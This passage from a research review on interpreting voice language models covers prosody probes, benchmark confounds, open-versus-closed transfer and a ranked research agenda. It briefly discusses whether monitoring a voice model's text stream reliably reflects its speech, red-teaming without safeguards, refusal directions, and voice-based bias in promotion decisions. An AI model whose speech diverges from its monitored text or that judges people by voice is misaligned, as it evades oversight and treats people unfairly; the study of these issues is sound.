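*From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, used voice conversion with human participants but tested the models on cloned voices from a text-to-speech system. Forty questions in six accents and two genders gave 480 recordings. On a measure of how closely a reply fits the question, LFMAudio2-1.5B scored 0.77 for the female Eastern European voice and 0.65 for the male one. Each combination of accent and gender had only one voice, so this gap could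 come from the two speakers rather than their gender. Qwen3-Omni was the most consistent across voices.

The method for rating replies also has to be fair. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) describes a similar test in which a judge model received the question and the reply but not the speaker's accent or gender, so its own biases about accents couldn't directly affect the ratings.

### One sentence, two stresses

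When a speaker stresses "back" in "Is the back door locked?", the question is about that door and not another. Stressing "locked" instead makes it about whether someone locked the door or just shut it. A researcher might want to know whether Moshi represents this difference.

1. Twenty people read 30 such sentences with both stress patterns. This gives 1,200 recordings of about two seconds, or 40 minutes of audio. A written context tells the speakers which meaning to convey. Yosha and colleagues also fixed the meanings first, and then one actor recorded 218 versions of 101 sentences. For a second set, StressPresso, they inferred the meanings from existing recordings by four speakers, which they consider a weaker method.
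2. Listeners mark the stressed word without knowing the intended one. If they disagree with the label, the researcher drops both halves of the pair.
3. A forced aligner finds the start and end of "back", and someone corrects the times by hand. An error of 40 milliseconds is half a frame in Moshi.
4. The researcher averages Moshi's activations over the frames of "back" in each version, giving h̄. Comparing a stressed "back" with an unstressed "locked" would be a mistake, because the probe could learn to tell the words apart.
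5. The probe, p(stressed) = σ(w·h̄ + b), learns from 15 speakers and 20 sentences. The researcher tests it on the other five speakers reading the other ten sentences.

A high score needs several controls before it means much.

| Control | What a high score on the control would suggest |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the stress labels | The test set leaks information, or the probe has too many parameters for the data |
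| Use an untrained copy of the model | The difference survives in any network, whether or not it has learned about stress |
| Give the probe only the length, loudness and pitch of "back" | Simple acoustic measurements are enough |
| Give the probe only the transcript | The wording gives away the label |

Probes can beat chance even on an untrained copy of the encoder. In three of Peng and Nuchged's models, probes for four emotions scored at least 69% on the representation passed to the language model, 28 to 35 points higher than with an untrained encoder. Probes on the untrained encoders must therefore have scored at least 34%, compared with 25% for guessing.

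The researcher can also make "back" equally loud in both recordings. If the probe's score then drops sharply, the probe was measuring volume. In encoders that use later audio, the activations for "back" may reflect the stress on "locked". To check for this, the researcher can cut out "back" and encode it alone, although this also removes context that helps to identify stress.

The probe's result is more informative alongside what the model says. Peng and Nuchged compare three conditions: the transcript alone, the audio, and the transcript with the cue stated in words. Their measure is

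recovery = (audio − transcript alone) / (transcript with cue − transcript alone)

Yosha and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this calculation for Qwen3-Omni, which chose the right meaning 64.6% of the time from audio alone and 84.8% when also given the transcript and the stressed words. A model that relied only on the transcript would get about 50%, so the recovery is (64.6 − 50) / (84.8 − 50), or 42%. People scored 92.6% from audio. A probe could show whether Qwen3-Omni loses the stress information before its last layers or retains it there without using it.

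Peng and Nuchged favour the second explanation for most of the cases they tested. They also patched in activations from matched recordings, which shifted the answers in the expected direction. But the patches pushed the model towards one answer whether or not it was correct, so this is weaker evidence than it first appears.

A researcher with fewer recordings can test a model without a probe. *Prosodic ABX* (Sun, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs such as "subject" the noun (A) and "subject" the verb (B), both spoken by one person, and a recording of the noun by someone else (X). After the sequences are stretched to align them, the model passes if its representation of X is closer to A than to B. Matching the speaker doesn't help, because X has a different voice from both A and B.

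Even these pairs aren't always minimal. In four of the 15 English pairs, moving the stress also weakens a vowel, and both people and models did best on such pairs. English listeners got 29% of the comparisons wrong, more than the worst of the 17 speech encoders tested (26%). On Japanese pitch accent, listeners got 9% wrong, while the best encoder got 19% wrong.

### What the existing sets vary

| What differs | Set | Size | Word timings |
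|---|---|---|---|
| Position of a pause | ProsAudit (de Seyssel and colleagues) | 4,685 test pairs | From the source corpus, but the new pause shifts them |
| Stressed word in a sentence | StressTest (Yosha and colleagues) | 218 recordings, one actor | None mentioned |
| Word stress, pitch accent or tone | Prosodic ABX (Sun and colleagues) | 15 English, 23 Japanese and 2,310 Mandarin pairs | Checked by hand for English and Japanese |
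| Emotion, speaker, noise or room | SALMon (Maimon and colleagues) | Apparently about 200 pairs per task | Used to splice some of the clips |
| Emotion, or the moment it changes | Counterfactual audits (Miller and colleagues) | 378 single-turn and 1,000 multi-turn items | None mentioned |
| Accent and gender | Cloned voices (Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues) | 480 recordings | None mentioned |

The size of SALMon is a guess from its scores, most of which are multiples of half a percentage point.

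Datasets that test words and grammar are closer to text datasets, because the two recordings in each pair can differ in wording. *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models* (Yang, Ho and Lee, 2025) describes sWUGGY, which pairs real words with invented ones that sound similar, and sBLIMP, which pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. CSZS extends the grammar test to several languages and to speech that switches between them. For individual speech sounds, researchers use pairs such as "beg" and "bag".

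A model's score on one kind of test set is a poor guide to its score on another. TWIST 7B, a speech language model, gave the real word a higher probability in 82.8% of sWUGGY's pairs, but on SALMon it gave a higher probability to the voice whose mood suited the words in only 51.5%. Human listeners scored 93.3% on the SALMon task.

Most of these datasets test a model's perception of speech. EmphAssess is closer to the problem of the whispered reply because it tests speech output. It measures whether a speech-to-speech model preserves emphasis when it paraphrases or translates a sentence.

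Expresso is probably the best dataset to start with for studying whispering. It includes happy, sad and whispered recordings of the same texts, which SALMon's developers used. It has four speakers, which is enough for a pilot study but not for a claim about whispering in general. Ordinary speech with word timings is easier to find. *Using Prosody to Predict Syntactic Structure* (2026) uses 44,000 aligned audiobook sentences from LibriTTS, which a researcher could search for near-matches.

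Licences rarely prevent academic work. RAVDESS and Expresso have Creative Commons licences that exclude commercial use. Several newer sets reuse recordings from older ones, so the older sets' licence terms may also apply. StressPresso comes from Expresso, SALMon takes speech from Expresso and VCTK, and ProsAudit comes from the Boston University Radio News Corpus.

### Detecting the synthesiser, remembering the speaker

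If all the whispered clips come from people and all the ordinary ones from a synthesiser, a probe can score perfectly by telling human speech from synthetic speech, without detecting whispering. A milder form of this error can occur even when one synthesiser makes every clip. To test whether tone matches content, SALMon used synthesised cheerful and sad readings of each sentence, and it reports that audio quality suffered most when tone and content conflicted. Many bad clips were removed by hand, but any remaining flaws would still be more common in the mismatched half.

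A good check is to train the probe on one synthesiser and test it on another, then on human recordings. Sun and colleagues found that the choice of synthesiser matters a lot. For English stress, the correlation across layers between error rates on synthetic and natural speech was 0.50 with Google's standard voices and 0.85 with the Kokoro synthesiser. For Japanese and Mandarin, Google's voices gave a correlation of 0.93.

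*Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) gives an example of a similar error in brain recordings. Participants imagined saying either whole words or single speech sounds, and a classifier could easily tell the two apart. When the researchers kept only the trials with single speech sounds, a small apparent effect of imagined speech disappeared.

The second error is to test on speakers who also appear in the training data. Vigneaux and Cole describe a split that preserves the proportions of the tunes but don't mention separating the speakers. With 30 speakers and about 154 recordings each, a random split would put over 100 recordings of every test speaker in the training set. This overlap would make the scores too high, so it wouldn't weaken their conclusion that Mimi represents the finer distinctions poorly.

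In small collections of acted speech, the training and test sets need to have different sentences as well as different speakers. RAVDESS has only two sentences, so splitting it by speaker alone leaves both sentences in both sets.

### Turn-taking tests without matched pairs

Full-duplex models have many test suites. *Continue, Adapt, or Yield* (2026) cites at least ten benchmarks or studies of these models. According to *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026), version 1.5 of Full-Duplex-Bench added four kinds of overlap: the user interrupts, says something like "mm-hm", or talks to someone else, or other people talk in the background. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025) introduces multi-turn conversations with an automated examiner. *Full-Duplex Interaction in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents HumDial-FDBench, which tests interruptions and has a public leaderboard.

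Suites such as Full-Duplex-Bench measure behaviour, and a probe trained on them could easily learn the wrong distinction. According to *DiffuPlex* (2026), all 200 interruptions in Full-Duplex-Bench v1.0 are synthetic, while all 119 examples of a user finishing a turn are real recordings from CANDOR, a collection of video calls. A probe could tell the two situations apart by detecting synthetic speech. *DiffuPlex* also gives the model a different text prompt for interruptions, so the model's activations would differ between the two situations before the user said anything.

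Natural conversation doesn't always contain enough examples either. Version 1.0 has only 55 clips for backchannels (short signals such as "mm-hm" that show someone is listening), so a model's score could be off by 13 percentage points by chance alone. For a French version, *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026) dropped this task from one of its datasets because there were too few valid examples.

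Control also conflicts with realism. *EchoChain* (2026) points out that the user in FD-Bench follows a fixed script, whatever the model says. A live examiner can respond to the model, but then two conversations soon differ in many ways and no longer form a pair.

None of the suites described here appears to provide the following pairs. Psychologists have long used edited recordings to study how people take turns speaking, so some usable material may exist outside research on speech models.

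| Property | A pair that would test it |
|---|---|
| Has the user finished or only paused? | "Is the back door locked", once as a full question and once as the start of "Is the back door locked or just shut?", both cut after "locked" |
| Is the user agreeing or interrupting? | The same word, "right", said as encouragement and as an attempt to take over |
| Is the user talking to the model? | The same question, addressed to the model and to someone else in the room |
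| Does the model listen differently while speaking? | The same recording, played while the model is silent and while it is mid-sentence |
| Do the speakers adapt to each other? | The same opening, followed by a partner who adjusts their pace and one who doesn't |

Audits by Miller and colleagues cover a related property, the turn at which a user becomes frustrated, but their conversations have no overlapping speech. Testing the last row of the table requires a conversation partner that can respond, such as a second copy of Moshi.

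The first three rows need only a few speakers, a quiet room and some listeners to check the results. Sun and colleagues recorded their English set with ten people, and the target words last 4.6 minutes in total. The fourth row needs no new recordings, because a researcher can force Moshi's own tokens to make it talk or stay silent while the same question plays.

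## Whether findings on open voice models hold for closed ones

Researchers can also use matched recordings to test closed models. They can ask GPT-Live-1 "Is the back door locked?" in a whisper and then in an ordinary voice, and compare the replies, but they can't see the activations that led to them. Findings from open models could supply that missing information if closed models work in a similar way.

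### What the owners have disclosed

According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), GPT-4o is an autoregressive model that OpenAI trained end to end, so one network handles text, images and audio. It answered speech in 320 milliseconds on average. The card does not specify how GPT-4o encodes sound or whether, like Moshi, it writes text before speaking.

OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) credits GPT-Realtime-2 with "GPT‑5‑class reasoning". That phrase describes the model's ability, and any claim that it shares weights with GPT-5 or descends from GPT-4o is conjecture. Its turn-taking is better documented. In the Realtime API, a separate component can detect when the user has finished. By default, it waits for 500 milliseconds of silence, but it can use a small turn-detection model instead. The server also cancels the model's reply by default when the user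 starts talking, according to OpenAI's developer reference. With these settings, GPT-Realtime-2 needs no internal equivalent of Moshi's padding tokens.

GPT-Live-1 is closer to Moshi in that one model processes incoming and outgoing audio together. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes it as deciding many times a second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or use a tool. OpenAI also says the model works with a separate reasoning model, originally GPT-5.5. Developers can use GPT-6 Astra or another company's model instead, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). OpenAI has not disclosed the parameter counts, architecture details or training data, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*.

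OpenAI mentions "audio tokens" in GPT-Live's context, but it could be counting continuous vectors as tokens, so the term doesn't prove that the model uses a codec like Mimi. OpenAI also says that GPT-Live-1 provides transcripts and response text "natively", which suggests, but doesn't confirm, that the model has an inner monologue.

Gemini Live uses Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which takes in audio, images, video and text and returns audio and text. Google DeepMind (2026) says in the model card that it is based on Gemini 3 Pro, and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the architecture. Again, we can only guess whether it has a separate speech module like Qwen3-Omni's Talker.

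### What comes back through the interface

GPT-Realtime-2 returns audio and a transcript of its reply. The API also offers token probabilities, but only for the transcript of the user's speech. A separate recogniser produces that transcript, so the probabilities describe the recogniser rather than GPT-Realtime-2. OpenAI warns that the transcript may not match how GPT-Realtime-2 processed the speech.

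GPT-Live-1 returns audio and transcript fragments for both speakers. The fragments have start and end times in milliseconds, which OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* calls approximate. Developers can also download a stereo recording with the user on the left channel and the model on the right. OpenAI doesn't appear to offer token probabilities for GPT-Live-1, and its *GPT-Live 1* lists fine-tuning as unsupported. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview* doesn't list token probabilities among the model's capabilities. Google Cloud documents optional transcripts of both speakers for an earlier Live model.

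| Available in an open model | Closest substitute in a closed one | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | None | Whether the model detected a whisper and ignored it |
| Probability of a supplied reply | How often a behaviour occurs over many runs | Preferences too weak to change the reply |
| Codec tokens | The finished audio | Which tokens the model chose |
| Score of Moshi's end-of-padding token | The moment when the model starts speaking | How close it came to speaking earlier |
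| A reply with forced text | An instruction to say certain words | How the tone would change with the wording guaranteed |

Repeated runs are a poor substitute for probabilities when a behaviour is rare. If a model whispers back 2% of the time, an experiment with 30 runs has a 55% chance of missing it (0.98³⁰). GPT-Live makes repetition easier, though, because a researcher can save a conversation and start many new sessions from the same point.

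### Reasons to expect similar mechanisms

Open and closed voice models both have to predict speech and text, and the speech comes from people whose voices vary in similar ways. A model that predicts the next sound well probably needs to represent the current speech sound, the speaker and whether they are about to stop. There may be only a few efficient ways to represent these things. Separately trained image networks tend to develop similar edge detectors for comparable reasons.

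In experiments by Sternberg and colleagues, speech models formed an internal transcript when they started from a text model and were trained on a suitable mix of speech and text. If Google trained Gemini 3.1 Flash Live in a similar way, it should form a similar transcript. Ultravox, which receives audio as continuous vectors, also forms a rough transcript, so the form of the audio input may not matter much.

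Most of the sparse autoencoder features in HuBERT's layer 10 reappeared when the autoencoder was retrained with a different random seed. This shows that the method can find the same features twice in one model, which is a weaker result than finding them in two separately trained models.

Companies also reuse each other's components. Alibaba withheld the encoder for Qwen3-Omni's speech tokens, but Chen later found that the public Mimi codec reproduced its behaviour. Other closed systems may also use existing components that their owners haven't disclosed.

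### Reasons to expect different ones

Findings on an open model may not hold for a closed one that uses a different codec. If the closed model's codec preserves whispering and Moshi's codec, Mimi, loses it, an explanation of how Moshi works without that information won't apply to the closed model. Scale could matter too, because a larger model may solve a task in a way that a 7B model can't.

Post-training is a stronger objection because open models show how much it can change behaviour. Fairly brief fine-tuning made PersonaPlex interrupt far less than Moshi, and OpenAI has presumably put far more effort into shaping GPT-Live's behaviour. A researcher who had studied only Moshi could have explained its interruptions correctly and still predicted PersonaPlex's behaviour badly.

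Closed products also contain parts outside the voice model. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks that can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or end the conversation. If GPT-Live stops mid-sentence, one of these checks may be the cause. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* states that all of the model's speech carries an inaudible watermark, and OpenAI has watermarked supported GPT-Live audio since 31 July. These watermarks shouldn't affect loudness measurements, but they could affect attempts to work out which codec made the audio.

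Orchestration particularly complicates the whispered question. If GPT-Live needs to check the lock, it passes the task to a backend, and OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* warns developers that delegation doesn't automatically send the audio. The backend may therefore receive the words without the whisper, as in a cascade. The voice model still receives the whisper and could answer quietly, but the backend would have no indication that the speaker was trying not to be heard.

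Long conversations can lose information in a similar way. When GPT-Live's context is more than 90% full, the service starts a replacement voice engine with the original instructions and up to 8,192 tokens of history. The replacement may have a record of what the user said earlier but not of how they said it.

The backend can also largely determine a test score. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, GPT-Live-1 scored 75.2% with its background model at high reasoning effort, while its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode, scored 0.7%. These figures are very weak evidence about the model that produces the speech.

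Closed models also change or disappear. OpenAI notes that the comparison scores in its system card come from the latest versions of older models, so they may differ from the scores at launch. OpenAI plans to shut down the original gpt-realtime on 20 January 2027, after which nobody outside the company will be able to repeat an experiment on it.

### How often findings recur in open models

A finding that holds in several unrelated open models is more likely to hold in closed models than one from a single model. Moshi and PersonaPlex count as one lineage here. Ultravox and the main model studied by Sternberg and colleagues are also partly related, since both build on Llama text models.

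| Finding | Lineages that show it | Evidence that it is general |
|---|---|---|
| The user's words become readable inside the model | Llama (Ultravox and interleaved models), Qwen (Qwen2-Audio), Moshi (PersonaPlex) | Moderate; the layers and methods differ |
| Tone is readable even when the model's answer ignores it | At least two, mainly models that answer in text | Moderate for listening, weak for speaking |
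| A model misses the first word of an interruption | Moshi and Raon-SpeechChat | Weak to moderate |
| A steering vector restores that word | Clearly in Moshi; uncertain in Raon-SpeechChat | Weak |
| Audio reaches the answer only in late layers | Qwen, but not DeSTA | Against |
| Different models have the same sparse autoencoder features | 50 to 180 of 6,144 matched per layer between HuBERT and Whisper | Against, with the matching method used |

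The results in the third and fourth rows are based on 100 questions per condition. In Raon-SpeechChat, the loss from interruption is probably real, but the 8-point gain from steering has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so it could be due to chance.

Broad findings recur across models more reliably than details such as which layer or feature is involved. So it is reasonable to expect that GPT-Live probably represents the words it hears, but not that its layer 23 controls listening.

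### Open and closed models on the same recordings

People tend to match the invented word "bouba" to a rounded shape and "kiki" to a pointed one. *Hearing Like Humans?* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models share this sense of how words sound. Six have open weights. The other two are GPT-Audio-1.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the study didn't test GPT-Live or Gemini Live. OpenAI lists GPT-Audio-1.5 as an option in the Realtime API, but that doesn't show how closely the model resembles GPT-Realtime-2.

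In the main experiment, the models heard 536 invented words, all recorded by one woman. They rated each word from 1 to 7 for roundness and, separately, for pointedness. The team sampled 30 answers per item and combined the average ratings into one score:

score = (rounded + (8 − pointed)) / 2

They then correlated each model's scores with people's. The four models that accept images also matched recordings of "bouba" and "kiki" to shapes.

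| Model | Weights | Correlation with people's ratings | "Bouba" matched to round, "kiki" to pointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.843 (ceiling) | 81%, 62% |
| Qwen3-Omni | Open | 0.470 | 18%, 77% |
| Kimi-Audio | Open | 0.415 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Closed | 0.392 | 100%, 100% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Open | 0.283 | 67%, 64% |
| GPT-Audio-1.5 | Closed | 0.231 | Not tested |
| Gemma4-E4B | Open | 0.044 | 51%, 50% |
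| Step-Audio2 | Open | −0.020 | Not tested |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Open | −0.033 | Not tested |

The closed models fall in the middle of the open ones on the ratings. Spectral tilt, the balance between low and high frequencies, best explained people's ratings, but none of the eight models relied much on it. Its correlation with the pattern of ratings was 0.431 for people and at most 0.058 for any model.

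Gemini did far better than the open models at matching sounds to shapes. Tsai and colleagues suspect that it recognised the two famous words used in the test. GPT-Audio-1.5's results fit the same explanation. It always labelled the two words as round or pointed as expected in eight of the ten prompt languages analysed, but it was poor at rating unfamiliar words. Repeating the shape test with some of the 536 invented words would show whether Gemini's success depends on recognising the famous ones.

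The similar correlations are weaker evidence for transfer than they look. If Q, G and H are the scores from Qwen3-Omni, Gemini and people, the correlation between the two models must lie in the range

r(Q,H) × r(G,H) ± √[(1 − r(Q,H)²) × (1 − r(G,H)²)]

which is 0.18 ± 0.81. The two models could therefore agree almost perfectly about which words sound round, or they could disagree strongly (−0.63). Tsai and colleagues don't report how closely the models agree with each other. Anyone with the ratings could calculate it in minutes, and it would be a better test of similarity than each model's agreement with people.

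They also applied the logit lens to Qwen3-Omni and found that it settled on a rating only in its last four to six layers. Words that people rated as round stayed mixed with words they rated as pointed through almost all the layers. For pictures of shapes, the ratings separated clearly from about layer 40. Nobody outside Google can check whether Gemini's weak ratings have the same cause.

Billa also compared open models with a closed one, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, which took in speech and answered in text. Gemini scored 51.9% on recognising emotion, well above the open models but level with the strongest cascade, so its lead over the open models doesn't show that it made better use of tone.

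When background chatter was as loud as the speaker, Gemini's accuracy on sentiment fell by 10.2 points and the cascade's by 2.6. Across sentiment and common-sense questions, the models that took in audio directly lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points. Open and closed models share this weakness, but the cascade's advantage could come from Whisper's unusually broad training, in which case it would not be evidence about how the other models work.

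Conversational timing varies widely among open voice models and among closed ones. On Full-Duplex-Bench, PersonaPlex is much closer to Gemini Live than to Moshi in how often it speaks during pauses, although it shares an origin with Moshi. OpenAI reports that its GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher on the same benchmark than its GPT-Realtime-2.1. Behaviour is therefore a poor guide to which models are built alike, and even a finding about one OpenAI voice model may not apply to another.

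### A prediction from PersonaPlex for GPT-Live

A more demanding test would start with a mechanism in an open model, use it to predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed, and check the prediction on a closed model. State inertia is a good candidate. When a user interrupts PersonaPlex, its internal prediction of the user's speech takes about 0.6 seconds to recover. If this delay causes PersonaPlex to miss words, it should have trouble catching a word spoken 0.2 seconds into the interruption but not one spoken after 1.2 seconds.

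1. Record 200 short questions with the essential word at five different delays, using filler such as "so, um" to move it later.
2. Play each question to PersonaPlex while it is silent and while it is talking. At each delay t, calculate D(t), the share of replies that name the subject when the model was silent, minus the share when it was talking.
3. Repeat this with Raon-SpeechChat, which has a different origin, and write down the expected result for GPT-Live before testing it.
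4. Play the same recordings to GPT-Live-1 and use the stereo recording to confirm that the model was talking when each interruption began.

D should be large at first and close to zero after about 0.6 seconds. Chang and colleagues measured a loss of 34 points for PersonaPlex when the essential word came first. With 200 questions per condition, the difference between the earliest and latest D has a standard error of at most 7 points, so a 34-point effect would be easy to see.

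Delegation could spoil the result, because the background model might infer a missing word from context. GPT-Live lets developers supply their own backend, so the researcher can connect a program that never answers and discard any trial in which GPT-Live calls it. At 20 seconds each, the 2,000 trials would take about 11 hours of audio and cost around $33 at OpenAI's price of 5 cents a minute. Even a new customer can run 25 sessions at once.

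### Why a match would prove little

GPT-Live could miss early words for other reasons. Its service might filter out the start of an interruption as possible echo, even though a recording sent directly through the interface has no echo. Or the model might receive the word but give it too little weight because it is still answering the previous question.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that GPT-Live shares PersonaPlex's mechanism. If it does, the predicted pattern should appear 90% of the time. If it doesn't, other causes might still produce the pattern 50% of the time. After a match, the probability of a shared mechanism is

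0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 44%

The match raises the probability of a shared mechanism by only 14 points, whereas a failed prediction would lower it to 8%. The test is therefore better at ruling out a shared mechanism than at confirming one. The starting numbers are invented, but the imbalance remains whenever rival explanations predict much the same behaviour.

A more specific prediction would help. If the rival explanations produced the predicted pattern only 5% of the time, a match would raise the probability of a shared mechanism to 89%. The exact delay wouldn't be a reliable test, because it could differ between the two models even if the mechanism is the same. PersonaPlex's 0.6 seconds corresponds to seven or eight of its frames, and GPT-Live's frame rate is unknown. The researcher would need an effect that doesn't depend on the frame rate and that echo filtering or a distracted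 model wouldn't also cause.

The transcript doesn't resolve this either. If GPT-Live's transcript includes "banana" but the reply ignores it, the word reached some part of the system. But a researcher can't tell where it was lost without knowing whether the same network produces both the transcript and the reply.

### What supervised access would add

OpenAI could test directly whether GPT-Live shares PersonaPlex's mechanism, and the experiment would take a few days. An outside researcher would supply recordings and a script that computes the kind of steering vector used on PersonaPlex. OpenAI would add the vector to GPT-Live's activations at the start of an interruption and return the scores. If the vector restored the missing word and a random vector of the same length had no effect, that would be far stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than any number of conversations through the interface.

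OpenAI already lets outsiders test versions of its models that customers never use. Its red team for GPT-Live, which included people from outside the company, tested the model without its system-level safeguards, starting before it had any safety training. Similar versions would let interpretability researchers separate the effects of the model, its safety training and the system-level safeguards. They would still need access to the model's activations to study a mechanism directly.

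As a smaller concession, a company could report the probability that its model assigns to a spoken reply supplied by a researcher. The researcher could then test, without seeing the weights, whether a whispered question makes a whispered answer more likely, as with Qwen3-Omni. The company might refuse because competitors could use detailed probabilities to copy its model, but it could limit the number of requests or run them itself.

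A company's results on its own closed model need checks because outsiders can't repeat the experiment and the company may prefer some answers to others. The researcher should choose the analysis in advance and agree with the company that it will publish the results whatever they show. Running the same script on PersonaPlex, an open model on which anyone can verify the result, and on a model trained not to show the effect would also help.

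Having a model's owner run the experiments suits hypotheses that someone has already worked out. Exploration needs supervised access to the activations themselves, because researchers often have to look at unexpected results and change the next experiment. If they work with the owner by email, they may also take days to notice that a hook is one frame off. Block's offer of early access to Dessa could be a first case of supervised access if it includes activations.

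## Which research questions to put first

Few groups are likely to get supervised access to a closed voice model, so most will have to choose questions they can study with open weights. Researchers have published many suggestions.

### What researchers have asked for

Some people want interpretability to cover more kinds of model. In 2023, EllenaR argued that a good set of tools should explain every part of a model, and worried that the lack of work on audio would leave parts of multimodal models unexplained. Mozilla Builders' *Insider Whisper* (2024) gives wide use as a practical reason to study audio models, since people downloaded Whisper large-v3 more than 4 million times in one month. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) has a section on interpreting a broader range of models.

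There are clearly too few causal experiments on speech models. The reading list by de Heer Kloots and colleagues has 30 entries on how these models represent sound and language, but only five on what causes their outputs. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* proposes repeating its SpiritLM experiments with other models, text backbones and datasets. SpiritLM recalls facts poorly from speech, and the paper suggests this may be because activations for spoken and written words point in similar directions but differ in length. A quick test would be to rescale the speech activations and see whether recall improves.

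*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) calls for tests of refusal with human recordings, since its own were synthetic. It also calls for research into whether audio affects refusal in ways that don't depend on an internal transcript.

*The Model Hears You* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers follow the principle of least privilege, giving a model only the information its job requires. A voice assistant that sets timers needs the user's words but not the user's age. The paper calls for research on restricting access to voice features, and for public tests of what models infer about a speaker without being asked.

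*A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) is one agenda for the wider field. Twenty-three people wrote it, including some from Gallaudet University, which serves deaf students, and AssistiveWare, which makes communication software.

One objection to research on how voice models work is that interpretability has yet to prove very useful even for text models. That is a good reason to prefer questions whose answers would change how people build, test or use voice models.

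### Disagreements about method

It seems better for groups to start with improvised code that answers one question, and generalise it when they need it for a second model, than to build shared tools first. Shared tools make results easier to compare, but people who build them before trying an experiment may support the wrong things. Glazer and colleagues, Chang and colleagues, and Foo and Lee all got useful results without a shared library for speech generators.

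Models that take in audio and answer in text have better software support, and their answers are easier to score. But researchers can't use them to study what determines the sound of a spoken reply. Qwen2.5-Omni is a reasonable compromise because a researcher can study its text answers first and add the Talker later.

The choice between released models and small purpose-built ones is harder. Released models are the ones people use, but most of the training data is secret. With small models, a researcher can change one part of the training and see what happens, as Sternberg and colleagues did. But if a small model is too weak to hold a conversation, researchers can't use it to learn why better models interrupt.

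Small models are most useful for checking methods. For example, a researcher could train one to answer quietly only when someone whispers, then see whether patching finds what causes the quiet answers. If it doesn't, a negative result from patching on Moshi would mean little.

SAEs suit open-ended exploration, while probes and patching take less work when the researcher already has a hypothesis. Probes alone don't show whether a model uses the information they detect. Foo and Lee found that the difference between harmful and harmless requests could be read almost perfectly at a point where removing it had almost no effect on refusal. SAE features have the same problem until someone changes them and measures the effect. The questions below start from specific hypotheses, so probes and patching should come first.

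### Ranking five questions

The table ranks five questions on four criteria, each rated by judgement: how much the answer matters for safety or use, whether existing weights are enough to answer the question, what new tools it needs, and how likely the answer is to hold for closed systems.

| Question, in order of priority | Importance | Existing weights enough? | New tools or data | Transfer to closed systems |
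|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the inner text stream determine what the model says aloud? | High | Yes | Very little | Moderate, if the closed model also writes text first |
| 2. How do accent, age or emotion alter answers? | High | Yes | Matched recordings | Testable for behaviour, uncertain for mechanism |
| 3. Does a spoken harmful request activate the same refusal representation as a written one? | High | Yes | Human recordings | Fairly good, if the model builds on a safety-trained text model |
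| 4. What reaches the speech output without passing through text? | Moderate to high | Yes | Code to control two inputs separately | Uncertain |
| 5. What decides when a model starts or stops speaking? | Moderate | Yes | Streaming code and edited recordings | Poor, since some products use a separate turn detector |

The question about the text stream comes first because the experiment needs few resources and the answer affects how far researchers can trust a model's text in other studies. Refusal is as important as the effect of a speaker's voice, but Foo and Lee have already answered part of the refusal question. A company building a product on Moshi could reasonably put turn-taking first.

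### Does the text determine the speech?

When Shih and colleagues trained Moshi to prefer better answers, they calculated each answer's probability from the text stream alone, following earlier work that used preference training to improve Moshi's factuality and safety. Leaving out the audio made training more stable, but it works only if the speech follows the text. Monitoring a voice model by reading its text relies on the same assumption.

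Moshi is the obvious model for testing the hypothesis that a model's text tokens determine the words it says. A researcher could ask it 200 questions with short answers and replace the key word in the text stream each time, for example changing "locked" to "open". Listeners would write down the word they heard. If Moshi still said the original word in a tenth of the replies, that would count against the hypothesis. With 200 trials, the researcher could measure such a rate to within about four percentage points.

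Moshi might say a word forced into its text stream and still depart from that text in ordinary conversation. To test this, a speech recogniser could transcribe a few hours of Moshi talking, and a person could check each mismatch with the text stream. Even a few mismatches that weren't transcription errors would matter to someone using the text to monitor safety.

The result may depend on how far the text runs ahead of the speech. In their survey, Arora and colleagues note that SpeechGPT generates a text sequence before the matching speech, while Mini-Omni and LLaMA-Omni generate text and speech in separate channels with a delay between them. In Yao and colleagues' FLM-Audio, the text leads the speech by up to about two tokens. Repeating the word swaps on these models would show whether a longer lead gives the text more control over the speech.

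### How a speaker's voice changes the answer

He and colleagues played models recordings of 43 synthetic voices, all saying "I consider myself a great construction worker", and asked whether to promote the speaker. They repeated this for a makeup salesperson.

| Role and model | Male voices promoted | Female voices promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Construction worker, GPT-4o | 65.0% | 34.8% |
| Construction worker, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.0% | 47.8% |
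| Construction worker, Qwen2-Audio | 45.0% | 65.2% |
| Makeup salesperson, GPT-4o | 45.0% | 26.0% |
| Makeup salesperson, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.0% | 82.6% |
| Makeup salesperson, Qwen2-Audio | 95.0% | 100.0% |

GPT-4o's 30-point gap for construction workers comes from only 20 male and 23 female voices, so its standard error is about 15 points. The gap is suggestive, but Qwen2-Audio's 20-point gap in the other direction could easily be chance. A study would need about 390 voices per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap this way.

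Qwen2-Audio is still a good model for a first experiment, because its weights are open and the decision needs only a text answer. Instead of counting promotions, the researcher can measure

s = log p(promote) − log p(don't promote)

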